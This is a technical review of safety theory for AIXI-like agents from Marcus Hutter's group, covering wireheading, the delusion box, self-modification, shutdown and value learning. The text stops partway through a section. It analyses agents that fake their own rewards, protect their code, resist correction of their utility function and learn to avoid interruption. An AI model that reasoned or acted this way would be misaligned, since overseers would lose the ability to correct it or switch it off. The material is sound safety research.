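# Safety theory for idealized Bayesian agents in Marcus Hutter's research group

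## The idealized agents and the assumptions behind them

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as the centre of his theory of universal artificial intelligence. He has worked on the theory ever since, at IDSIA in Switzerland, the Australian National University and, since 2019, DeepMind in London, according to his website, *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers can prove things about it. From about 2011, Hutter, his students and their co-authors used AIXI and related agents to study how a very capable reward-maximizing agent would behave and how people could make one safe.

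The questions began informally in Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), where he imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, released into society. He guessed that it would probably not hack its own reward system, because doing so would lead to its death and therefore to little long-term reward. He expected it to manipulate or threaten its teacher, and he left open whether it would be friendly. He argued that mathematics could eventually replace such guesses with definite answers, because AIXI is completely defined. Researchers have since tried to do this, but their results vary greatly in strength.

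### Acting on a whole history

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In Hutter's version, the agent chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy gives the probability of each next action after any history. A world-model gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history and action. The agent does not know the true environment, μ, which has the same form as a world-model.

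The fullest single treatment of this setting is Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hutter supervised. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has finitely many actions and possible inputs. Together with discounting, these assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists. The setting assumes very little else. Most reinforcement learning theory works with Markov decision processes, in which the current state holds everything the agent needs for a good decision. Many Atari games fit that description if the state is the last four video frames, but Leike's example of a trip to the supermarket does not, because the shopper has to remember what is missing at home. Hutter's setting does not require the environment to be a Markov decision process, or to reset as an Atari game does after a loss.

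An environment in this setting can be computable even if no finite list of states captures its rules. For example, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an environment that gives a reward only when the agent outputs "prime" or "composite" and the word correctly describes the number of the current time step.

To compare policies one needs a single number, the value. For a policy π in an environment ν after the history h up to time t, it is

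$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here r is the reward at step k, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, which keeps the infinite sum finite. The expectation is over everything that could happen from now on if the agent follows π in ν. Dividing by Γ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without it, the value of every policy would shrink to zero over time, and long-run comparisons would be trivial. With the usual geometric discount of 0.99 per step, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight, so later rewards hardly affect the agent's choice.

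### Weighing world-models

Since the agent does not know μ, it starts with a class of world-models and gives each one a prior, a positive weight for how much it believes in that model before seeing any data. The weighted average of the models is the Bayes mixture, written ξ. After each observation, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the observation, then rescales the weights so that they again sum to one, which gives the posterior.

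Suppose two world-models each have prior ½, and at each step the first assigns probability 0.9 to a reward and the second assigns 0.5. The mixture predicts a reward with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If a reward arrives, the first model's posterior rises to 0.45/0.70, about 0.64, and the mixture's next prediction rises to about 0.76. If the next step then brings no reward, the first model's posterior falls to about 0.26, because it had assigned that outcome a probability of only 0.1. Neither posterior ever reaches exactly zero, since that would require an observation to which the model had assigned probability zero.

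AIXI applies this to the largest class Hutter could use, all environments that a computer program can generate, and takes its prior from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff's prior is defined using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. It gives each program the weight 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A ten-bit program gets 1/1024, and a program twenty bits longer gets about a millionth of that, so the prior favors simple programs but rules none out. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that summing over programs this way gives the same predictions as a Bayes mixture over probabilistic models in which each model's weight depends on the length of the shortest program that computes it. Environments that involve randomness therefore need no separate treatment.

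### AIXI's decision rule and why no computer can run it

In its simplest form, with a fixed lifetime of m steps and no discounting, AIXI chooses its action at step k by the rule that Hutter writes in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, ℓ(q) for its length in bits, and U for the universal machine. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when fed the actions from step 1 to step m, print exactly the given observations o and rewards r. These include past observations and rewards, and AIXI learns because a program that fails to reproduce them contributes nothing to the sum. The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end of the agent's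 life. Step by step, the alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action in reply, as a chess program looks ahead through moves and answers. "Arg max" means the action with the highest result.

The rule requires the set of all programs that print a certain string, but some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no general procedure can tell which ones. A machine could run every program side by side and add each program's weight when the matching output appeared. Its estimate would rise towards the right sum, but no one could ever know that it was close. Hutter's 2012 survey called AIXI "limit-computable", meaning that some procedure could keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on a correct one. Leike proved that this is false. When two actions are equally good, the running estimates of their values can keep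 switching order, so the choice may never settle. An agent that accepts any action within a small fixed margin of the best avoids this problem and is limit-computable, though still far from practical.

### What such an agent learns, and what it may never learn

Nearly every favourable result about these agents rests on realizability, the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive prior weight. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) says that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their class. Leike thinks the assumption is weak when the class holds all computable environments, since quantum mechanics and general relativity, as physicists now formulate them, are computable. This defence is fair for an agent that stands outside the world it acts on, but much weaker for one whose hardware is part of that world, or for a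 world with a second AIXI in it, which no computable model can contain. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a more modest reading, in which the mixture is just an effective way to pool predictions and none of the models has to be true. However, the convergence proofs that follow still need the truth to be in the class.

Under realizability, the true environment μ has a positive prior weight w(μ), so the mixture gives every possible sequence of events at least w(μ) times its true probability. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) identifies this property, called dominance, as the key to the strong convergence results. Suppose w(μ) is 2 to the minus 100, and a forecaster's surprise at an outcome is defined as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that outcome. Then over any stretch of time,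 the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of a forecaster who knows the true environment by at most 100 bits. The agent therefore cannot go on making bad predictions forever. Leike states the consequence for rewards, which is that when the agent follows any policy π, the value the mixture assigns to π converges to its true value with probability 1.

This is on-policy convergence. The agent learns to predict what will happen if it keeps acting as it does, but it need not learn anything about actions it never takes. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step, and the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time in every model the agent considers. In model A, the right lever gives 0.9 each time. In model B, pulling the right lever once ends all reward permanently. If the agent assigns probability ¼ to A and ¾ to B, switching to the right lever has an expected reward of 0.9 × ¼,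 or about 0.23, per step. The left lever gives a certain 0.5, so the agent pulls that one. Both models predict the same rewards for the left lever, so the agent's beliefs don't change. If A is true, the agent loses 0.4 of reward at every step forever, even though it predicts its own rewards perfectly and its choice is optimal given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI can end up in the same position if its prior is bad enough.

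The dead right lever in model B is a trap: a situation from which no action can recover the reward that was once attainable. The real world is full of traps. Leike mentions a robot that drives off a cliff, and crossing the street at the wrong time. Most reinforcement learning theory nonetheless assumes them away, usually by requiring environments to be ergodic, which means roughly that the agent can always get from any state to any other. (Leike's definition is stricter: it must get there eventually under any policy at all.)

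There is a good mathematical reason for the assumption. A learner finds out what an action does by trying it, and if one try can be fatal, nobody can guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as an agent who knew the truth from the start. A standard guarantee that Leike quotes limits the learner's lost reward to a quantity proportional to the environment's diameter, the number of steps needed on average to get from one state to another. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

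Cohen and colleagues object that this simplification differs in kind from the usual ones. An algorithm designed for textbook noise tends to do only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for a world without traps can fail catastrophically in a world that has them, and its theory doesn't cover such failures. They also find it odd that theorists define success by value from the present history onward. Under that definition, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because no policy available from there does better than its own.

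### Why study agents with unlimited computation

Wireheading means getting high reward by interfering with the reward signal instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a button to stimulate the reward centre of their brains through an implanted wire.

Leike wrote in 2016 that the learning algorithms of the day could not wirehead because they usually had no access to their own workings and were not smart enough to understand them. The good behavior of weak systems was therefore poor evidence about strong ones, which is the best argument for studying idealized agents. If an agent with unlimited computation and the best possible use of its data still wireheads, faster hardware and better learning will not fix the problem. The fault must lie in the goal, the prior, or the way the agent connects to the world.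 Unlimited computing power makes games such as chess trivial, because an agent can search every line of play. It does not make learning to act in an unknown environment trivial, and these researchers study the difficulties that remain.

An agent that is safe with infinite computation may become unsafe when approximated, and AIXI may fail because of some peculiarity that no real system shares. Leike recommends treating AIXI as a description of strong AI with the details left out, not as a plan for building it. When he wrote, neural networks already easily outperformed the working approximations of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter add that developers now train frontier systems mainly to predict the next token of text, with reinforcement learning in an important but secondary role. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, still treats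 universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of the continuum along which machine intelligence might develop.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Hutter's group has supported its claims about these agents in different ways, including thought experiments. In a thought experiment, the author describes one environment and works out what the agent would do there. This is enough to show that the agent's definition doesn't rule out a behaviour, but not how common the behaviour would be, because the author chose the environment to produce it. A gap in the reasoning can also go unnoticed until someone tries to turn the argument into a proof.

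On-policy convergence is a limit theorem that holds in every environment to which the prior gives weight, but it does not bound how long convergence takes. An agent could predict badly for a billion steps without contradicting it. This is a serious weakness for safety because the damage may come early. An explicit bound, such as the 100 bits above, applies from the first step. How reassuring it is depends on its size and on what it counts, since an agent could use up much of its 100 bits on one fatal surprise.

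Experiments replace the ideal agent with a program that can run. In *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis from Hutter's group, Aslanides (2016) put a simplified Bayesian agent that planned six steps ahead into a small maze. One square dispensed reward, and another let the agent modify itself. The agent searched normally for the dispenser until the self-modification square came within six steps, then went straight to that square. After that, all its inputs were maximally rewarding and it stopped doing anything useful. So the effect does not require infinite computation. Aslanides placed the self-modification square in the maze, however, so the experiment does not show how often a real system would come across one.

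The historical record of theses, job moves and author lists can show that ideas from this theory reached DeepMind, and roughly when, but not whether they are right, since a laboratory can adopt a mistaken idea as readily as a sound one.

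## Thought experiments and proofs about self-deception, self-modification and shutdown

AIXI takes whatever arrives on its input channel as its observations and rewards, and nothing in its definition stops its own actions from altering that channel. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring of IDSIA and Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech worked out what several agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could rewrite their own inputs.

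### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the world into an "inner environment" and a delusion box between it and the agent. At each step the inner environment produces an observation, and the box applies a function to it before the agent sees the result. The agent writes that function, so each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment does not receive the program, so it cannot penalize the agent for using the box. A real counterpart would be a robot that reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward.

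Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way and differ only in what they maximize and how they weight the future.

The reward-seeking agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of future steps. The reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. Outside the box it expects some average r̄ below 1. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to that. Ring and Orseau make the comparison as unfavourable to the box as they can: trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, and an honest agent in a world without a box earns the full reward. The agent still prefers the box when

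$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 by honest work will use the box by the time P passes two thirds. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. Only an agent that already gets the maximum reward honestly has nothing to gain from the box.

The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a set pattern. It can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the payoff. The agent can program the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If the display takes three steps and real success takes eight, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. A goal defined by observations can therefore be even easier to fake than a reward.

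The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it makes the box output something monotonous. It becomes confident that the box exists after fewer prediction errors than it makes before working out the rest of its world, because the many possible environments that contain a box together have more prior weight than the true environment alone.

The knowledge-seeking agent does best when its observations rule out as many environments as possible. It cannot be surprised by a program it wrote, and it learns nothing about the inner environment while the box is running. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers an idealized version that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent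 may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This conclusion seems premature, because an agent that seeks only knowledge has no reason to do useful work or to avoid harming people while it experiments.

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard (2012) remarked in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. One gap is that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to make P as high as the argument requires. Hibbard likewise says in his restatement that the agent can push P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. But an agent whose prior makes experiments look dangerous may never try a delusion box.

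The comparison of rewards is sound once the agent believes the box exists, and Hibbard notes that it does not depend on AIXI's prior. A better prior would therefore not remove the problem. Hibbard instead proposed changing the goal so that the agent computes its utility from a learned model of the world.

### Survival and the Simpleton Gambit

Nothing can harm the agents described so far, so they lose nothing by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. For the reward-seeking agent, they considered a special case in which the code is always either the original program or a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets the box to show zero reward. The agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step while the original code lasts, but the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. The best reward-seeking agent therefore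 behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

Such an agent only has to falsify the reward, so it can let the rest of the observation through and watch for threats. This is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to replace the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state in which to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

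This reasoning counts against Hutter's guess that a humanoid AIXI would leave its reward system alone to avoid dying, since an agent that understands the danger can take the reward and also protect itself. However, Ring and Orseau's exact equivalence depends on a case they designed to produce it, in which losing the code always means losing all reward.

The companion paper *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks) considers a milder kind of environment, which can read the agent's code but not change it. The agent can change its own code, though, and the environment can reward it for doing so. The paper introduces the Simpleton Gambit, in which a Nobel Prize winner whom you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you forever happy, all-knowing or immortal,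 whichever you choose. In exchange, you will become as intelligent as a stone, and there is a small chance that the operation will go wrong.

According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximizer accepts an offer of utility in exchange for its intelligence if it believes the offer. Suppose a reward-seeking agent expects an average reward of 0.6 if it declines, 1 forever if it accepts an honest offer, and 0 forever if it accepts a fraudulent one. It should accept whenever it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be honest. The same reasoning applies to any agent whose utility the environment can supply without further effort from the agent. The agent values its intelligence only as a means to utility, so it will give up that intelligence for enough utility, even though it could not then correct a mistake about the offer.

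Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Ring and Orseau point out that this proof requirement would not stop the agent from using the delusion box, because the box does increase expected utility as the agent defines it.

### Three ways to score a future that includes self-modification

The first proofs about self-modification from Hutter's own group appeared five years later. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued informally in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions share it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in Hutter's framework and found cases where it fails.

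They defined two models of self-modification. In the first, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. In the other model, the second part is instead a utility function, which the agent's next version will act to maximize. The agent can leave itself unmodified by choosing its present policy or utility function again. By design, the agent in both models can make any available modification at any step.

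Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already prescribe different actions after different experiences. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock does count as modifying itself, even though this would not usually be called reprogramming.

Everitt and colleagues then asked how an agent should score a future in which its policy or utility function may change. They considered three value functions. Leaving out some of the notation, with u for the utility function, γ for the discount factor and π for the policy, the value of an action at time t is

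$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents both score future steps with their present utility function. The ignorant agent calculates as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while the realistic agent predicts the future using the policy it will actually have.

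Their example is a chess program that gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It finds a bug in the text interface where it enters its moves, and the bug lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, and that normal play earns an average of 0.6 per step under the original utility function. After the change, every move would have the same utility, so suppose the program would play carelessly and earn only 0.05 per step under the original function. In the formal model, the program can make a good move at the same step as it changes its utility function, so the first step still earns 0.6.

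| Agent | Scores the future with | Assumes the future actions come from | Value of keeping the old function | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will really have | 6 | 1.05 |

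Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always installs the constant utility function is optimal, because it scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum. This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts how its future self will act. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent would then care only about staying in that condition and become hard to stop, or would not care whether anyone shuts it down.

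The ignorant agent gives a plan the same value whether or not it includes a self-modification. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may do itself serious damage by accident. According to Everitt and colleagues, this is the typical flaw of agents whose designers assumed that actions can never affect the agent itself. The standard definition of AIXI includes that assumption.

They proved that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is about to install a successor that would respond badly to some possible observation. It could instead take the same action in the world and keep its original policy. That alternative would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after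 this one. Since the agent gives every observation positive probability, the alternative has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would have chosen it.

The incentive disappears because the agent decides before the new utility function exists. The chess program evaluates the switch by its current utility function, which rewards winning at chess. A future self satisfied with any move would win fewer games, and its satisfaction doesn't count in the evaluation.

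Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. This is an improvement for safety because an agent with several optimal policies might not pick a safe one. Under the theorem, the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code, and designers do not have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

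### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do to it. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step, since a real system would have to learn which of its actions change its own workings. An agent with the right value function but a poor model of itself could still damage itself. The proof also requires the first policy to be exactly optimal, and it covers only the histories that actually occur, so a later policy may behave badly in situations the agent never reaches.

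Another assumption is that observations depend only on what the agent does in the world, not on its self-modifications. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the environment reads the agent's code and rewards it for becoming a simpleton. A realistic reward-seeking agent that believed the offer would still accept it, because the promised rewards make accepting better than refusing under its original utility function.

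The theorem also does not address the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues say it shows only that the chess program will not change its utility function. The program might still alter the chessboard software so that it reports high rewards for lost games. If the original utility function just returns the latest reward, a realistic agent will keep that function and feed it false rewards.

Even where the theorem shows how to build an agent that keeps its goal, the result is reassuring only if that goal is right. If the designers have specified the utility function wrongly and want to correct it, the realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it refuses to become content with any chess move. If learning works by gradually changing the agent's utility function, the agent has a reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because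 exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Death as missing probability

Resistance to correction matters most when people want to switch the agent off. AIXI's standard definition does not explicitly cover being switched off, but in 2016 Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter found a natural way to interpret its mathematics as including death.

Some programs in AIXI's mixture never print a next observation, so the probabilities that the mixture gives to all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. Researchers had mostly treated the shortfall as a technical nuisance. Martin and his co-authors interpreted it as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning it will receive no further observations. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent assigns a probability of 0.03 to dying at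 the next step.

The missing futures contribute nothing to the expected total reward, so the agent in effect treats death as a reward of 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.7 per step if it lives, it will try to survive. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the range to −1 to 0. The agent then expects −0.3 per step if it lives and still 0 if it dies, so it will choose death if it can.

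In most decision problems such a shift would change nothing, because it would lower the value of every option equally. Here it lowers the value of living but not the value of death. An engineer who treats the reward range as a harmless convention may therefore be deciding whether the agent tries to stay on or tries to end itself. Hutter's guess about the humanoid robot also depends on the range, since death deters the robot only if life is worth more than 0.

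Martin and his co-authors also proved that the agent's belief in its own survival increases over time. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two world-models, one in which it is safe and one in which it dies with probability 0.1 at each step. At first it expects to die at the next step with probability 0.05. After surviving 30 steps, it gives the dangerous model a weight of only about 0.04, and its estimate falls to about 0.004. This is correct Bayesian reasoning, but an agent that had survived 30 steps in the dangerous world by luck would be just as confident. Because an agent never observes its own death, the evidence it gathers can only lower its estimate of the danger.

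### Agents that do not learn to avoid interruption

Shifting the rewards does not produce an agent that simply lets people switch it off. In 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead considered interruptions that a learning agent survives, and asked how to keep the agent from learning to prevent or seek them.

In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in. Suppose that sorting earns 0.6 and a completed trip outside earns 1, but half the trips are interrupted and earn nothing. The robot then earns an average of 0.5 for going outside, so it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. In other circumstances, an agent could learn in the same way to disable its off switch.

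Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with an outside one. They called an agent safely interruptible if its own policy still converges to what would be optimal in a world without interruptions. Interruptions may become almost certain to succeed over time, as long as this happens slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring.

Whether a standard learning algorithm is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its value estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of taking an action in a state by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of what follows. Q-learning calculates that later value from the best action available in the next state, even if the agent takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, which may be imposed by a person interrupting the agent, so its estimates come to reflect the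 interruptions while Q-learning's do not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for its convergence. Sarsa is not, but it becomes so if its update uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

The result also extends to an idealized, uncomputable agent for all deterministic computable environments, provided the agent does suitable extra exploration. It does not cover AIXI itself, because AIXI may stop exploring.

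These are limit theorems, so they allow an agent to resist interruption for a long time before its behavior converges. They also assume the agent can keep exploring, which a trap would prevent. Q-learning ignores interruptions because it calculates as if its own policy will always choose the next action. In the theorems about self-modification, the same mistake makes the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues indifferent to damaging itself. The mistake is useful in Orseau and Armstrong's work, but an agent that correctly predicted that people would interrupt it, and scored the result by its present goal, could again have a reason to stop them.

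## Agents that hold or learn a utility function

A reward-maximizing agent can keep its goal intact and still feed itself false rewards. Several researchers therefore designed agents that do not maximize reward. Some of these agents receive no reward and score possible futures with their own utility function. Others treat reward only as evidence about which utility function is right.

### Scoring a history without a reward

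Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a design of each kind. The simpler one is the observation-utility agent. It holds a fixed function U that gives a score to every complete history h, from the first step to the last. At step k it chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,U(h),$$

where P is the agent's probability that its life will turn out as h, given the history so far and the action a. The formula leaves out the notation for later actions.

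Suppose engineers want a machine to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. If a supervisor rewards the machine by pressing a button, a capable reward-maximizer has a reason to take control of the button. An observation-utility agent instead scores each possible future with a utility function U before it acts. U might count the hours in which the agent's thermometer shows about 20 degrees. Pressing the button adds nothing to that count, so the agent has no reason to take control of the button.

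The agent could still fool the thermometer by putting it in a small heated box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also scores its observations with a fixed function, and it uses the delusion box. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected to a version of AIXI with a utility function over the whole sequence of actions and observations, because such a function still takes in only what the agent can see. Since the sequence includes the agent's actions, a designer could give a score of zero to any sequence in which the agent boxes the thermometer, but would then have to foresee every other way of fooling it.

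Dewey's first agent also leaves open who writes the utility function. A machine acts as its programmers programmed it, and Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that the formal specification may fit their intentions poorly. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give "make humans happy" as an example of a goal too vague to write down easily. They add that the agent applies the function to its own internal description of the world, which the designers may be unable to read if it is in a neural network.

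### Learning which function is right

Dewey's second agent, the value learner, starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule P(U | h) that gives the probability of each one after any history. It chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

The inner sum averages the candidates' scores for a future h, weighting each score by the probability its candidate would have at the end of h, when the agent has seen more evidence than it has now.

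The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* explains why this matters, using a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. A correct delivery is worth 1, and asking where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores every plan with its present beliefs, flying to either place is worth 0.5, and asking first lowers this to 0.4. With Dewey's rule, the drone expects to know the right destination by the time it delivers, so asking first is worth 0.9.

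The same post points out that the inner sum depends only on h, so one could compute it in advance for every history and call the result U′. The value learner is therefore an observation-utility agent that maximizes U′. Its goal is stable because the rule for updating its beliefs about utility is part of its definition, and no action can alter that rule. But the designer still has to write a fixed function of histories, now as a rule for interpreting evidence. If the rule treats all praise as genuine, the agent has a reason to obtain praise by any means. The post suggests asking whether the agent would raise its expected utility by pressing an imaginary button that rewrites human brains.

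Approximating the ideal value learner can also give an agent a reason to modify itself. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead cares now about steps 1 to 10, but at the next step it will care about steps 2 to 11. By its present standard, it would do better to modify itself to look only nine steps ahead next time, then eight, and so on. The ideal value learner avoids this problem because it plans to the end of its life, but no real system can plan that far.

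### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard proposed applying the utility function to the world that the agent infers from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but is confident are resting in the kitchen. He cares how they are and estimates this from his mental model of the house, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make the model less accurate.

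An agent of this kind spends a training period exploring. It then adopts the single program q that best explains its history, taking both the program's fit and its length into account. The program has internal variables z, some of which the agent never observes directly. The utility of a history is an average over the values these variables might have:

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Because designers cannot know in advance which variables the agent will learn, they write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm searches the learned model for a match. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard accepts that his method cannot work in arbitrary environments, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world for it to work there.

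He tested the idea on two small examples. In one, the world contains a switch that is set to a random position every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next position correctly, and it can also overwrite its own view of the switch, which amounts to a simple delusion box. The agent leaves the box off because it averages 0.875 with a clear view, predicting three steps out of four correctly and guessing the fourth, but only 0.5 with the box on, when it has to guess every step. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent makes the opposite choice, because its score depends on what it sees and not on the switch itself.

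So the claim holds in this example only because the agent needs the information that the box would hide. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Hibbard notes that observing then adds no value under the agent's utility function. Such an agent neither gains nor loses by using the box, so it might use it by accident. Hibbard also says that his two examples are not a proof about any broad class of agents.

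A wrong model is more dangerous. Suppose the greenhouse agent has only ever seen the thermometer show the correct air temperature. The shortest program that fits its history may use one variable for both the reading and the air temperature, and the specification "temperature of the greenhouse" will then match the thermometer reading. If the agent later finds that it can raise this variable by warming the thermometer in its hand, it will do so, expecting the plants to benefit. From outside, this looks just like wireheading. The agent might eventually learn a better model if it observes the plants wilting.

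In Hibbard's example, the agent can tell the switch from its view of the switch because during training it briefly overwrote the view and then saw the old position return. His defence against the delusion box thus relies on the agent having first experimented with one. He also mentions that coincidences could teach the agent a false rule, such as a link between its actions and random changes in the world. He thinks this is very unlikely after long training in such a small world, but the definition gives no protection if it happens, because it uses only the most probable program. A rival explanation that is almost as probable has no influence on the score.

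A correct model does not prevent tampering if the utility function refers to the wrong part of that model. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent has no incentive to corrupt its sensors if its utility depends only on the state of the world apart from those sensors. But a sensor's display is also part of the world, so a utility function defined on the world state can reward a high number on that display, which gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it.

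People are also part of the modelled world, so if the utility function refers to what they value, the agent could increase its utility by changing their values. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the agent evaluate outcomes by the values of people at an earlier time. The agent could then gain nothing by making future people easier to please, provided it had learned the earlier people's values correctly.

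### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter designed value reinforcement learning to keep the convenience of reward, which lets a supervisor mark results as good or bad, while removing the agent's reason to fake it. The agent takes one action a, which leads to a state of the world s. A judge with the true utility function observes the state and issues an honest reward. This reward passes through the agent's sensors, which are part of the state and may distort the reward, and the agent sees only the resulting number r. If the judge can be bribed or frightened, one has to treat that as another distortion of the reward signal.

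The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(s | a) is its probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is its probability of seeing reward r in that state. C(u) is its prior belief that u is the true utility function. C also yields a prediction of the reward, because an honest judge with function u would award u(s):

$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u).$$

B predicts the number that will appear, while C predicts the number that an honest judge would give. If the sensors work, the two should agree. If the agent has rewired a sensor to always show 1, B gives that reading a probability of nearly 1, but under C, it is as uncertain as before whether the state deserves a 1.

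The value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by what the agent will believe about utility after seeing the reward:

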